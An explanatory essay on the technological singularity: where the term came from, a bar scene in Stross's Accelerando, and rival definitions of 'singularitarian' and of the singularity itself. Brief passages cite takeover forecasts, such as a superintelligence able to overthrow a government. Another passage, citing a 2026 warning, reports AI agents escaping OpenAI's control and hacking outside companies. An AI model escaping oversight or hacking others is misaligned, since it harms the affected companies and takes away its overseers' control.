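# Singularitarians and the technological singularity: what the words mean and why the event is hard to date

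## Where the idea came from and the question it raises

The technological singularity is a proposed break in human history caused by technology, usually through the creation of minds more intelligent than human ones. The idea goes back at least to a conversation between two mathematicians before 1957. Science-fiction writers, computer scientists and heads of technology companies have since taken it up, but they disagree about what the break would be, whether it will happen, and when. Some think it has already happened. A singularitarian is someone who believes in the singularity. Since 2000, the word has also meant someone who wants the singularity and works to bring it about.

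Three terms from computing come up in nearly every discussion of the singularity. Artificial intelligence (AI) is the broad name for machines that do things people need intelligence to do, such as playing chess or writing a letter. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means an AI system that can handle roughly the whole range of intellectual work a person can, rather than one or two tasks. Superintelligence is a mind far more capable than the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. It need not be a machine, though most people who use the word mean one. None of these terms has a precise boundary, so two people can agree on every fact about a system and still disagree about whether it counts as AGI.

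### A question in a bar

A short scene in Charles Stross's novel *Accelerando* (2005) contains most of the disagreement. It comes from the chapter "Router", which Stross first published as a story in *Asimov's SF Magazine* in September 2002. The scene takes place in the 2040s, aboard a starship about the size of a drink can. The passengers are about sixty uploads, people whose brains have been mapped and who now run as software. They are nearing a brown dwarf (an object bigger than a planet but too small to burn as a star) about three light-years from Earth, and pass the time in a simulated copy of an old Amsterdam café.

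Three of them, Pierre, Su Ang and Boris, are drinking there when a journalist named Donna joins them. She orders a wheat beer and immediately asks, "Do you believe in the singularity?"

"Am I a singularitarian, do you mean?" says Pierre, with a fixed grin. He takes Donna's question to be about what sort of person he is, and apparently not a flattering one. Donna waves this away. She wants to know whether he believes in the concept of a singularity and, if so, where it is.

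Pierre's first reply is a joke. He compares the singularity to the Rapture, the belief of some American Christians that the faithful will one day rise bodily into heaven, and drinks to "the rapture of the nerds". The joke was already in circulation. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *Singularity* traces a near-identical phrase to a character in Ken MacLeod's novel *The Cassini Division* (1998). Donna ignores the joke and asks when the singularity took place, which assumes that it already has. Three people give her five answers.

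Pierre says, without giving a reason, that the singularity happened four years ago, when the crew "instantiated" the ship (started running its simulated world with copies of themselves inside).

Ang puts it back in the 2010s, when the father of the ship's owner set some uploaded lobsters free. In the novel, the lobsters are the first uploads, a hybrid of spiny-lobster nerve tissue and assorted old software, and they escape from a laboratory onto the internet. The owner's father negotiates their freedom in return for their help in running a factory in orbit. Ang doesn't defend the date either, but her reason may be that this was the first time anything that had lived in a body got loose as a program.

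Boris says the singularity hasn't happened yet, and he is the first to offer a definition. He says a singularity "implies infinite rate of change achieved momentarily", after which beings from before it can no longer predict the future.

Pierre now changes his mind, or pretends to. He says the singularity happened on 6 June 1969, at eleven in the morning on the American east coast, when one IMP sent the first packets of data to another. (An IMP, or Interface Message Processor, connected a computer to the ARPANET, the forerunner of the internet. The real first link came a few months after the date he gives.) He argues that everyone has since lived in a universe that nobody could have predicted from what came before.

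Boris's second answer is that the singularity is rubbish, Christian mysticism recycled for atheists. On this view, it has no date because it is a religious idea rather than a forecast.

Ang is hurt by this. She protests that they are human minds who moved out of their own heads while still awake, and now run on a computer the size of a fingertip, far from home and about to plug into a network that ancient aliens built. She asks how Boris can call a fundamental change in the human condition nonsense. Boris partly backs off. "The singularity is nonsense, not uploading or -" he begins. Ang smiles at him, he wilts, and Donna asks about the lobsters before they settle the question.

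The scene is useful because these people have no facts to argue about. They have lived through the same history, including a decade in which the narrator reports more technological advances than in all of human history before it. If people disagreed about the singularity only because they don't know the future, the dispute should be settled by the time these people have that drink, but they still can't agree on whether the singularity has happened.

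Pierre and Boris agree that people before a singularity could not have predicted what comes after it. Boris also requires an infinite rate of change, which puts the event in the future. Pierre requires only unpredictability, so a morning in 1969 qualifies, as many other mornings presumably would. His argument is flippant, but people outside novels have made it too. According to the Encyclopedia of Science Fiction, some hold that the networked present is already beyond anything earlier versions of the same culture could have predicted, so some version of the singularity is behind us.

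Boris's two answers are less contradictory than they look. If "singularity" requires change at an infinite rate, it probably describes nothing that can happen to a society of physical beings, so "not yet" means "never". Pierre's statements are harder to reconcile, because he mocks the idea and then gives two dates for it, some seventy years apart.

The narrator also gives a date. The passage just before the bar scene opens with greetings from the last megasecond (a million seconds, or about eleven and a half days) "before the discontinuity". That would put some kind of break in the very near future, which is closer to Boris's "not yet" than to any other answer at the table. But Stross writes "discontinuity" there instead of "singularity", and doesn't explain the term.

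### Where the word came from

Boris's definition covers only part of the mathematical meaning. In mathematics, a singularity is a point where a function stops being well-behaved. For example, 1/x grows without limit as x shrinks towards zero and has no value at zero itself. This kind of singularity is called a pole. The Encyclopedia of Mathematics entry *Essential singular point* describes another kind, an essential singularity, where the function approaches no limit, finite or infinite. An example is e^(1/x), which grows without limit as x approaches zero from the positive side but approaches zero from the negative side. With complex numbers, x can approach zero from any direction in a plane. Inside any circle around the singularity, however small, the function then takes every possible value infinitely often, with at most one exception, which for e^(1/x) is zero.

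When a function is written as a sum of powers of x, it needs only finitely many negative powers near a pole, such as 1/x or 1/x², but infinitely many near an essential singularity. So "singularity" does not have to mean "goes to infinity", although Boris takes it that way.

Physicists use the word for something related. A black hole is a region from which nothing, not even light, can escape, and Einstein's theory of gravity generally puts a singularity at its centre. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Singularities and Black Holes* (2009) describes this as a breakdown in spacetime itself. The usual definition is that an observer's path through space and time stops after a finite time, and no larger map of the same spacetime would let it continue. The singularity is distinct from the event horizon, which is the edge of the black hole, and writers on technology have borrowed both images.

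Two oddities of singularities in physics also apply fairly well to the technological singularity. Many physicists take a predicted singularity as a sign that the theory has failed at that point, so the word may describe the limits of a theory more than an object in the world. A singularity also has no proper location, since location needs a well-behaved geometry and the geometry has broken down. Some physicists and philosophers therefore prefer to speak of "singular spacetimes" rather than "singularities". Donna's question about "where it is" may be a joke about this.

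The first person known to have applied the word "singularity" to technology is John von Neumann, the Hungarian-American mathematician who helped to found game theory and worked on early electronic computers. The evidence is one sentence in *John von Neumann*, an obituary that Stanislaw Ulam (1958) wrote for the American Mathematical Society. Ulam recalled a conversation about the ever faster progress of technology and how it was changing the way people live. These changes seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race", past which human affairs as we know them could not go on.

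That is a thin basis for a founding text. Ulam gives no date for the conversation and does not claim to be quoting. "Gives the appearance of approaching" is also much weaker than a prediction. On 30 December 1957, Ulam (1957) sent a first draft of the obituary to the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, with a letter explaining that he had written it in haste to meet a deadline. He still had time to correct it, so the haste is no reason to think the sentence wrong, but it is risky to rely heavily on its exact wording. Ulam and von Neumann would both have known the technical meaning of "essential singularity". If Ulam intended that meaning, he was describing a point near which the curve approaches no limit, finite or infinite. But he may just have meant "essential" in the everyday sense.

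The context matters more than the adjective. Ulam tells the story right after reporting von Neumann's worry that humanity might lose interest in abstract science and turn to entirely different things. The sentence is about the pace of technology and its effect on human life, and it doesn't mention intelligent machines.

In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the statistician I. J. Good reasoned that a machine better than people at every intellectual activity would also be better at designing machines, and so could build machines better than itself. Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, used the word "singularity" in connection with such machines in a short magazine piece in 1983, the earliest use recorded in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's entry *Singularity*. In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), he argued that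 minds greater than ours would end the human era. The inventor Ray Kurzweil brought the idea to a much wider public with *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), which predicted the event for 2045.

Vinge said that he and von Neumann meant different things by the singularity. To Vinge, von Neumann seemed to mean ordinary progress, whereas Vinge considered superhuman intelligence essential and would not count technical riches without it. In a conference talk, *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005*, he explained that he used the word in its general mathematical sense, for a place where some regularity is lost, and that nothing need become infinite there. He took from physics the idea that the rules change and that what lies beyond is harder to know. On that account, Boris has added a condition that Vinge, the word's best-known user, did not want.

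By Vinge's test of greater-than-human intelligence, the singularity has already happened, though nobody in the bar considers this answer. Stross's narrator says that by the 2040s of the novel, the best minds have extensions that out-think their biological brains by many orders of magnitude. The Kirkus Reviews critic read *Accelerando* in roughly this way, taking the singularity to be the emergence of artificial intelligences superior to humankind and placing the opening chapters, set in the 2010s, just before it.

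### What the event is, when it happens and who believes in it

Donna asks for a date, and the dates she gets disagree because each speaker is dating something different. No one can date the singularity without first saying what it is. Even the definition in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction covers three things: technology radically transforming society, artificial general intelligence outpacing human intelligence, and the transition to posthumanity. There is no obvious reason for these to happen in the same decade, and a date for one is not evidence about the others.

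Even if people agree on what the singularity means, they may not be able to give it an exact date. Vinge distinguished a hard takeoff, in which the whole transition might take less than a hundred hours, from a soft one, which takes years and whose beginning and end people might dispute. He listed *Accelerando* as an example of a soft takeoff. If the takeoff is soft, several of the answers in the bar could be honest attempts to date different stages of the same transition.

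Pierre's question, whether he is a singularitarian, can be answered separately from both of these, and Stross himself is a good example. He wrote one of the best-known novels about the singularity, but in a 2011 essay he complained of emails from readers who took him for a zealot who believed it was imminent. Overcoming Bias' *Stross on Singularity* reproduces the complaint, along with his reply that Santa Claus doesn't exist. In the excerpt that ran in Boing Boing's *Skeptical take on Singularity* (2011), he predicted that neither a hard nor a slow takeoff would come, only "increasingly solicitous machines" that sense people's needs and respond to them. Boris, who is himself one of the marvels Ang lists, accepts them all but wants nothing to do with the singularity, because he objects to the faith he thinks comes with the word.

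## What a singularitarian is

Pierre says the word "singularitarian" with a fixed grin. Few people outside the novel were willing to call themselves singularitarians either, according to Slate's *Singularity, transhumanism, humanity+* (2014), an article about the best word for discussing the future. Lincoln Cannon is a transhumanist, someone who wants to use technology to go beyond human limits. People often took him for a singularitarian because he spoke warmly of Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. He rejected the label in *4 Reasons I Don't Identify as a Singularitarian* (2016).

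The Slate article uses "singularitarian" to mean someone who advocates the event, while Cannon uses it to mean someone who advocates the idea. These meanings differ slightly, because people can promote an idea either because they hope it will come true or because they are afraid it will.

### From believer to activist

Mark Plus, one of the Extropians, coined the word "singularitarian", and later accounts date it to 1991. The Extropians were transhumanists who wanted to live indefinitely and become more intelligent, and they liked inventing words. Plus used the word for anyone who believes the concept of a singularity. When the philosopher Max More (2001) revised the Extropians' lexicon, he credited Plus with another coinage from June 1991, "evoluture" (an organism that evolved rather than being created by someone). He left out "singularitarian" but counted it among the obvious omissions.

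By then the word belonged to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught AI theorist who co-founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence in 2000 and wanted to build a movement. In a recollection reproduced on Alignment Forum, a website for AI-safety researchers, he said he had asked Plus for ownership of the word because Plus hadn't done much with it, and Plus agreed.

Yudkowsky (2000), in *The Singularitarian Principles*, defined a singularitarian as someone who wants people to use technology to create an intelligence greater than their own, and who works to bring this about. This replaced an older definition, which he quoted without naming its author, of a singularitarian as someone who "advocates the idea that technological progress will cause a singularity in human history". In his version, "-arian" means an active advocate instead of a believer, and "Singularity" means the event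 itself instead of the idea of it.

He seems to have had a practical reason for preferring the event to the idea. He asked readers to imagine the last few years before the singularity, with an AI on every personal computer and programmers openly discussing how to set off the final stage. He expected everyone who took the singularity seriously to be trying to affect it by then. A word for people who believe in the idea would cover all of them, including those trying to prevent it, so it would be nearly useless. He also expected the real singularity to look nothing like the human concept that people dream about, so someone attached to the dream might not care for the event at all.

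### Yudkowsky's four conditions

In an earlier draft, Yudkowsky tried to make every principle a strict test of membership, and had to hedge most of them until they were dull. In the published version, only four principles are part of the definition: Singularity, Activism, Ultratechnology and Globalism. Another five describe what most singularitarians think, but a singularitarian can reject any of them.

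The principle of Singularity concerns what a singularitarian believes the event will be, and it allows very different beliefs. One person might expect very fast economic growth that ends poverty and hunger. Another might expect machines to turn the whole planet into tiny computers and upload everyone into a private paradise. A third might refuse to predict anything. Yudkowsky thought these differences should have little effect on how people divided their efforts, though he admitted that in practice people were influenced by the future they imagined.

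His definition differs from the earlier ones because it requires activism. He gave rough scores of 25% for helping when a chance comes along, 50% for looking for chances, and 80% for full-scale planning to create them. These scores aren't measurements, but they show that he thought of membership as a matter of degree. He conceded that activism might consist of waiting for something to do for many members, as long as they had the will to act.

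Yudkowsky's Ultratechnology principle required the singularity to be a natural event that people brought about with machines. His test was whether they did it by pressing a button or by chanting a spell. A new philosophy wouldn't count, however much it improved people's thinking, because he required greater-than-human intelligence to involve better hardware. Religious people could be singularitarians, and could even believe that the singularity would trigger Armageddon, as long as they used separate words for the two events and kept the belief out of the engineering. He said anyone whose actual goal was Armageddon should call themselves an Armageddonist.

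Globalism rules out a private singularity. Yudkowsky described a woman who thinks that the first person to become an upload will win everything and shut out the rest of humanity, and who wants to be that person. She is working for a singularity, but he did not count her as a singularitarian. He compared the word with "libertarian", which describes someone who wants liberty for a whole society, possibly for selfish reasons, and not someone who wants it only for himself. A singularitarian could likewise seek godhood, but had to believe that it was open to everyone. A singularitarian could even expect the singularity to exterminate humanity, as long as she expected it to kill her too.

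Yudkowsky's singularitarian has to want the singularity and be willing to share its consequences, but does not have to think it will be safe.

### How the meaning loosened

The activist meaning lasted for a while, at least among activists. Gordon Worley, who edited the *Singularitarian FAQ*, repeated it there and concluded that a person can expect the singularity without being a singularitarian. He wanted people who could help write the software more than he wanted converts.

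Ray Kurzweil then gave the word a different meaning for a much larger audience. In a chapter of *The Singularity Is Near* called "Ich bin ein Singularitarian", he defined a singularitarian as someone who understands the singularity and has reflected on what it means for their own life. This drops the requirement to do anything, and doesn't mention wanting the event. But "understands" implies that there is something true to understand, so a sceptic who has reflected on every argument for the singularity and rejected them all probably doesn't qualify.

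Kurzweil himself acted on his reflections by taking supplements to "reprogram" his body chemistry, hoping to live until medicine could stop ageing. He also shared Max More's dislike of "passive Singularitarianism", in which people neglect present problems because they expect the future to take care of them. But he called all this his personal philosophy and did not make it a condition for using the word "singularitarian".

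The two meanings were in use at the same time, sometimes at the same event. Yudkowsky's Singularity Institute and Kurzweil launched an annual Singularity Summit in 2006. Singularity University, a separate organisation, opened in 2009 to teach people about accelerating technology. It had almost nothing in common with the Institute except the word "Singularity", and *The Singularity Wars* describes the confusion between the two.

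The futurist David Wood, who has "singularitarian" on his business card, uses the word for a set of six beliefs about AGI. In Transpolitica's *The Singularitarian Stance*, he lists them as the beliefs that AGI is possible, that it could arrive within a few decades, that it would fundamentally change human existence, that people would find it very hard to control, that some possible outcomes are terrible, and that others are wonderful. Wood adds that nobody can rule out any date for its arrival as too early or too late.

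Wood requires singularitarians to worry about AGI, but not to want it or build it. Some optimists expect a superintelligent machine to be superethical too, and therefore to refuse to harm people. Wood gives several reasons for doubting this. For example, clever people are not reliably good, and a machine's idea of perfect ethics might give people as little weight as a construction company gives ants. Such an optimist could be an exemplary singularitarian by Yudkowsky's definition but not qualify as one by Wood's. Yudkowsky was once such an optimist. When he revised the *Principles* in 2001, he recalled having been sure that superintelligent meant super-ethical, and added that things had since become "a bit more complicated".

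In its loosest sense, the word covers anyone who predicts a singularity. LessWrong's *Singularitarianism* (2013) records this use, which roughly returns the word to the meaning Plus gave it. It also notes Yudkowsky's suggestion, perhaps a joke, that the original activists should rename themselves "Elder Singularitarians". Critics often prefer the loose sense because it lets them describe people who have never used the label. The philosopher Émile Torres includes singularitarianism as the S in TESCREAL, an acronym for seven overlapping ideologies. Torres's *The Overton Window Shifts Toward TESCREAL* (2026) announces plans for an institute to oppose these ideologies, which Torres says are driving the effort to build a "Digital God", though few of the people making that effort are likely to call themselves singularitarians.

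### Belief, desire and action

These definitions mix three things that don't always go together: believing that the singularity will happen, wanting it, and working to bring it about. Belief alone was enough for Plus. Yudkowsky asked that people want the singularity and work toward it, with enough belief to make the work seem worthwhile. Kurzweil asked for belief and some thought about it, and Wood asks for several beliefs, two of them alarming.

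Some people expect the event and dread it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, summarised the views of one of them, the AI-safety researcher Paul Christiano. If nobody slows down, Christiano sees about a one-in-three chance that a superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government will exist within a year. He thinks going as fast as possible has a 50% chance of ending disastrously, so he wants developers to pause work on better algorithms until they can handle the dangers.

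Christiano fits Wood's definition well and arguably fits Kurzweil's, but he doesn't fit Yudkowsky's because he is trying to delay the event. Plus's definition is harder to apply than it looks, because it depends on whether someone believes in the singularity, and Christiano gives a probability that it will happen by a certain date. Someone who sees a one-in-three chance of rain doesn't exactly believe that it will rain, though they may well take an umbrella.

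An engineer might spend her career making AI systems more capable without believing superintelligence is possible or wanting it. Yudkowsky's shorter gloss, "one who acts to increase the chance of a Singularity", would unintentionally include her. His full definition excludes her because she doesn't see greater-than-human intelligence as a goal, and none of the other definitions covers her either. Yudkowsky expected people like this to exist, and wrote that nobody had to be a singularitarian to get involved. If the singularity happens, many of the people who brought it about may never have been singularitarians in any sense, so the size of the movement is a poor guide to how close the event is.

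Someone can also fear the singularity and still act to influence it. In *Emad Mostaque Has A 50% P(Doom) & A Plan To Lower It*, Shapira interviewed Mostaque, the former head of Stability AI, the company behind the image generator Stable Diffusion. Mostaque puts his P(doom), slang for the probability someone gives to AI causing a catastrophe such as human extinction, at 50%. He has nevertheless started another AI company, because he thinks supplying governments and the public with open AI systems would improve the chances of survival. He might count as a singularitarian under the *Principles*, which require only that a person find the singularity better than the alternatives. But trying to make a dangerous event safer differs from trying to bring it about, and Yudkowsky's percentages don't distinguish between them.

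Kurzweil would count someone who hopes for the singularity and does nothing as a singularitarian, as long as they had thought about it. By Yudkowsky's standard they barely qualify, unless they are waiting for a chance to help. Political critics also have this person in mind. In IEET's *Transhumanism, Technoprogressivism and Singularitarianism*, the sociologist James Hughes asked whether a guaranteed income for everyone would arrive as the painless result of magical technology. He suspected that people would have to fight for it in the ordinary arguments about welfare and tax. Hughes also expects radical technological change this century, but he objects to treating it as a reason to stay out of politics.

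### Yudkowsky fails his own test

In 2000, Yudkowsky thought that humanity's best chance of survival was to create the singularity as fast as possible. He expected someone to eventually build either a superintelligence or a superweapon, and a superintelligence might at least have a conscience. He opposed bans on dangerous technologies because he thought they would leave development to rogue states and terrorists. He also argued that a superintelligence certain to kill everyone might still be a goal worth sharing, since dying in the creation of something better seemed less pointless to him than dying of old age.

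In September 2025, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published a book called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: Why Superhuman AI Would Kill Us All*. A year later, Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026), in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer*, gave away a thousand electronic copies "in celebration of still being alive and fighting". Shapira (2026), in *Eliezer Yudkowsky Post-Debate Reaction, Elon's New Frenemy*, recommended another of Yudkowsky's recent essays to viewers, "Only Law Can Prevent Extinction". The essay marks a second reversal, because in an older interview with Horgan, *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins*, he doubted that any law he could reasonably decree would delay AI for very long on a planet where computers were already everywhere.

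Yudkowsky now believes that superhuman AI is possible but that building it under present conditions would be a catastrophe, and he campaigns against it. By his own definition of 2000, he isn't a singularitarian. However, the *Principles* allow a member to favour only a particular kind of singularity, so he might still qualify if he would welcome a superintelligence that somebody knew how to make safe. But he works to prevent the kind that companies are trying to build.

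If the end of human history counts as a singularity, however, he still fits the definition he rejected, which covers anyone who advocates the idea that technological progress will cause a singularity in human history. By excluding him, the new definition has done what he intended, which was to remain useful when the event came close and everyone was trying to influence it.

### The rapture of the nerds

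Boris dismissed the singularity as recycled Christian mysticism, and many people who have never met a singularitarian have heard the short version, "the rapture of the nerds". Ken MacLeod's 1998 novel has "the Rapture for nerds". *The Rapture of the Nerds by Charles Stross and Cory Doctorow*, a review in the Los Angeles Review of Books, credits him with the first use and calls it dismissive and ironic. Nobody seems to have found an earlier one. The joke is about two years older than the *Principles*.

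Stross helped to spread the phrase, but his complaint was partly about lazy plotting by other novelists. In an interview quoted by Canavan (2008), he said that many writers had misunderstood Vinge's idea and used it as "magic pixie dust that could do anything". He credited MacLeod with the phrase but changed "for" to "of". It has since come to be used as an accusation of faith.

People who know the technology have also compared singularitarianism to a religion. *Future of AI 5* (2016), a post on the blog of the machine-learning researcher Neil Lawrence, describes a creed called "Singularism", with prophets and a day of judgment. Lawrence suspected that some influential people without a religion were less comfortable with the shortness of life than they had thought, and that this faith was taking religion's place.

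The most detailed comparison is in *Apocalyptic AI*, where the religion scholar Robert Geraci (2008) set popular books about robotics and AI beside early Jewish and Christian writing about the end of the world. He found that the writers of both feel alienated from the world as it is, look forward to a heavenly new one, and expect people to change so that they can live there in purified bodies. In the books about AI, the writers are alienated because bodies are limited and die, and the new world is a virtual one that people enter by moving their minds into machines.

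His main examples were Kurzweil and the roboticist Hans Moravec. Geraci and Robinson (2019) explained in *Introduction to the Symposium on Artificial Intelligence and Apocalypticism* that even the order of events is similar. In one Christian scheme, Jesus reigns on Earth for a thousand years before the world ends and God creates a New Jerusalem. In the technological scheme, machines make a paradise on Earth before they replace biological life altogether. Geraci and Robinson argue that people who promote immortal minds in machines are doing religious work, and so are competing with churches, but they don't treat the similarity as proof that the technologists are mistaken.

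Geraci's pattern also fits much of the *Principles*. Yudkowsky wrote of 150,000 deaths a day and of survivors living in quiet desperation, and hoped for an "Apotheosis" in which every human being could grow without end. But he was less certain of the outcome than apocalyptic writers usually are. He accepted that this future might be unattainable, and that superintelligences might break people up for spare atoms. Kurzweil and Worley fit the pattern better in this respect, since both called the singularity inevitable.

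More recently, *The AI Apocalypse* (Thelot, 2026) extended the comparison to people who fear the event. It begins with the hopeful dream that Geraci described, then turns to those who expect a quasi-magical machine to outwit humanity and destroy it. The comparison therefore still applies to someone who, like Yudkowsky, has largely given up the hope of heaven.

In 2012 the logician Selmer Bringsjord and two co-authors argued that believers in the singularity are fideists, people who hold a belief on faith. They were interested in how people justify belief in weighty, unseen events far off in time, and their standard example was the miracles of Christianity. They concluded that neither deductive argument nor evidence adequately supports belief in the singularity, by which they meant only the prediction of superhumanly intelligent machines. They did not conclude that the singularity won't happen.

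Part of their case was that we can't be certain human-level AI will ever exist. No one can prove that human minds aren't more powerful than any ordinary computer, and if they are, no ordinary computer could match them. That is logically possible, but it is a weak reason to call someone a fideist. Hardly any forecast about technology would pass if every premise had to be certain. Vinge made this point in a published reply. He thought pure deduction was of little use outside mathematics, and recommended that planners consider several scenarios and watch for symptoms and benchmarks. He also granted that some of the people involved might be a little fideistic, but he didn't mind, because he thought entrepreneurs needed some faith.

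The co-authors made a better point about vagueness. They had searched believers' writings for an account of how superhuman intelligence would differ from the human level, and reported finding none. If people can't say what they expect, it is hard for evidence to count for or against it. Vinge's modest answer was to take a machine that can pass for a human in conversation and run it much faster.

Their description is also dated. Nobody has yet seen a superintelligence, but an event that Christiano gives a one-in-three chance of happening within a year is hardly far off. The 2026 warning from Yudkowsky and colleagues relies on things that have already happened, such as AI agents automating hours of programming work, and others escaping OpenAI's control and hacking outside companies. Someone can accept those facts and still reject the conclusion, but that is a disagreement about what the evidence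 supports.

### What singularitarians reply

Yudkowsky anticipated the charge. He made Ultratechnology part of the definition because he expected "a lot of loonies" to arrive if the movement went public, and wanted grounds for calling them posers. The principle answers the accusation of mysticism well, because the singularity, if it comes, will result from something people built. Singularity Utopia (2011) went further in *Will the "Geek Rapture" Nonsense Ever Stop?*, calling the singularity the opposite of religion because it depends on confidence in human skill instead of faith in supernatural powers. But this doesn't answer Geraci, who knew the technology was supposed to be real and was comparing people's hopes for it to religious hopes.

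Kurzweil's position is easier to criticize as religious. He wrote that being a singularitarian was a matter of understanding, not faith, and that he came to his views by trying to time his inventions. But he also wrote that the purpose of the universe is to move towards greater intelligence. In a printed dialogue with Bill Gates, he agreed that the world needs a new religion and, when asked whether that religion has a God, answered "Not yet, but there will be." Yudkowsky asked people who saw the singularity as humanity's moral destiny to keep quiet about it.

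The other common reply is that singularitarians have no church. An older version of the Alignment Forum entry pointed out that they have no authoritarian dogma, no definitive text and no required mystical beliefs. Yudkowsky took this seriously. In September 2000, after one member of the movement asked for a vote on whether they should be "Singularitarians" or "Singularians", someone on a mailing list suggested "Eliezerarians". Yudkowsky (2000) told him to wash his mouth out with soap. He wrote that this was not a cult and that he had no authority over any other singularitarian. In the *Principles*, he added that if all the others died in a trucking accident, the last one would carry on alone.

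The Alignment Forum entry also claimed that believers get no long-term benefit that non-believers miss. Globalism supports this, since everyone shares the same fate. Kurzweil's version doesn't fully support it. He thought people of his generation could live long enough to live forever if they used existing medical knowledge, but that most wouldn't, because they didn't know they had the chance. On that view, people who understand the singularity are more likely to be alive for it, though Kurzweil would no doubt say the same of anyone who takes good medical advice.

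A religious person can also reject the charge that the singularity is a religion. Cannon, who helped found the Mormon Transhumanist Association, has no reason to use "religion" as an insult. In *Technological Singularity as Religious Ideology*, Cannon (2011) agreed with another writer that the singularity is not in itself a religion, though it is compatible with religious views.

Even if the resemblance is as close as Geraci thinks, it doesn't make the prediction false. A large nuclear war would also resemble the Book of Revelation, and that isn't evidence that it can't happen. The resemblance matters more when someone offers the number or passion of believers as a reason to believe. If Lawrence is right that fear of death draws people to the idea, they might have believed it even if the evidence were much weaker. The same goes for people drawn to catastrophe. Thelot mentions a fondness for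 a list of predicted dates for the apocalypse. Every date on such a list that has passed was wrong, so it is fair to ask anyone proposing a new one how they arrived at it.

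## Three meanings of "technological singularity"

Whether and how people date the singularity depends largely on what they mean by it. Yudkowsky (2007) sorted the usual meanings into three schools: accelerating change, the event horizon and the intelligence explosion. For each school, he listed a core claim, a stronger claim and a few advocates.

The core claim of accelerating change is that people use technology to make more technology, so change keeps getting faster. Most of us expect about as much change as we have seen in our own lives, so we expect too little. The strong claim is that progress follows smooth curves, usually exponential ones, in which a quantity doubles at regular intervals, and that plotting these curves lets us predict fairly precisely when new technologies, including AI, will arrive. Yudkowsky listed Kurzweil, the futurist John Smart and, with a question mark, the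 writer Alvin Toffler as advocates.

The event horizon takes its name from the edge of a black hole. For about a hundred thousand years, nothing on Earth has been more intelligent than people, and human brains have produced all our progress. The core claim is that technology will soon improve on those brains, and that the result will be much stranger than most science fiction. The strong claim is that nobody can predict the result at all. Yudkowsky illustrated this with Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997. Anyone who could always predict Deep Blue's moves would have to play chess as well as Deep Blue. By the same reasoning, only a superintelligence could predict what a superintelligence will do. Vinge was the only advocate Yudkowsky named.

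The core claim of the intelligence explosion is that intelligence produces technology, so a technology that increases intelligence creates a positive feedback loop. People with computers in their brains, for example, would probably use their extra intelligence to design better ones. The strong claim is that this process runs away, like a nuclear chain reaction, and produces superintelligence before it meets any physical limit. For that to happen, each improvement has to lead on average to more than one further improvement of similar size. At an average of 0.9, a single improvement starts a series that adds up to ten and then dies out, while at 1.1 the fiftieth round alone contains about 117 improvements. Yudkowsky named Good and himself as advocates of the intelligence explosion.

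He also complained of a fourth meaning, "Apocalyptism", which he thought people invented after reading a blog post about a newspaper article. In this version, some crazy nerds believe that an unspecified huge nerd thing will happen.

### Good's argument for an intelligence explosion

Good (1959), in *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, had already written that a good enough machine could design a better one, and that an "explosion" would clearly follow. He set out the argument more fully in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. With one unstated step filled in, it runs:

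1. An ultraintelligent machine is one that far surpasses any person, however clever, at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can.
4. Those machines could design better ones still, and so on. This is the intelligence explosion, and it would leave human intelligence far behind.
5. So the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention people need ever make, provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

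The first three steps are hard to dispute because Good built the conclusion into his definition. But a machine that could design a better one might not do so. Good mentioned a science-fiction story in which a machine refuses because it would lose its job. He replied that such a machine could gradually improve itself by acquiring new equipment, which would let it keep its job.

The fourth step is weaker. Good thought an explosion would "unquestionably" follow, but it follows only if the improvements don't shrink too quickly. Suppose the first machine designs one that is 50% better than itself, and each later gain is half the size of the one before. The machines would then improve forever, but none would ever be twice as good as the first. Nothing in Good's premises rules this out, and it took a long time for anyone to fill the gap. Sandberg's 2010 survey, *An overview of models of technological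 singularity*, still found a "notable lack" of models of how an intelligence explosion could occur.

Good's argument also starts with a machine that already far surpasses everyone, so it doesn't explain how people would build one. He addressed this gap with an economic argument. The scientist B. V. Bowden had said on British television that there was no point in building a machine as intelligent as a man, because it is easier to make human brains by the usual method. Good agreed that such a machine would be uneconomical, but he thought it fairly probable that the same builders could make an ultraintelligent one for twice the price. He gave no calculation for this. In Yudkowsky's version, the feedback starts as soon as some mind is more intelligent than the most intelligent people, and the resulting explosion takes intelligence far beyond theirs.

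Good thought it more probable than not that an ultraintelligent machine would be built before the end of the twentieth century. He was wrong, but none of the five steps in the argument contains a date, so the failed forecast doesn't refute it. He added that the machine would transform society in an "unimaginable way", which sounds more like the event horizon than the intelligence explosion.

### Why the strong claims conflict

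The three core claims are compatible. Accelerating technology might produce minds more intelligent than ours, and those minds might speed up technology further and be hard to predict. The strong claims, however, conflict. Yudkowsky gave the example of someone who extends Moore's law past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI to make predictions about 2099. If the strong claim about the event horizon is true, she can't do this, because she is trying to outguess minds far better than her own. If the strong claim about the intelligence explosion is true, her predictions will be much too low, because human engineers produced the trend she is extending and the new engineers will think at the speed of transistors.

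The event horizon and the intelligence explosion also conflict with each other, although the 2099 example doesn't show it. Anyone who says that intelligent machines will keep improving themselves until they approach the limits of physics is predicting what minds more intelligent than ours will do. If such minds are absolutely unpredictable, they might stop improving themselves long before then.

These conflicts begin only when the superhuman minds arrive, so one can consistently predict their arrival from a trend and refuse to say anything about what follows. One can also give up one of the strong claims, as Kurzweil did. Kurzweil (2006), in *Response to ‘The Singularity Is Always Near’*, explained that by "singularity" he meant an event horizon, not a point of infinity. He took this image from the rival school but not its strong claim. He thought that seeing past the horizon was merely difficult,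 and that people could still make meaningful statements about the other side.

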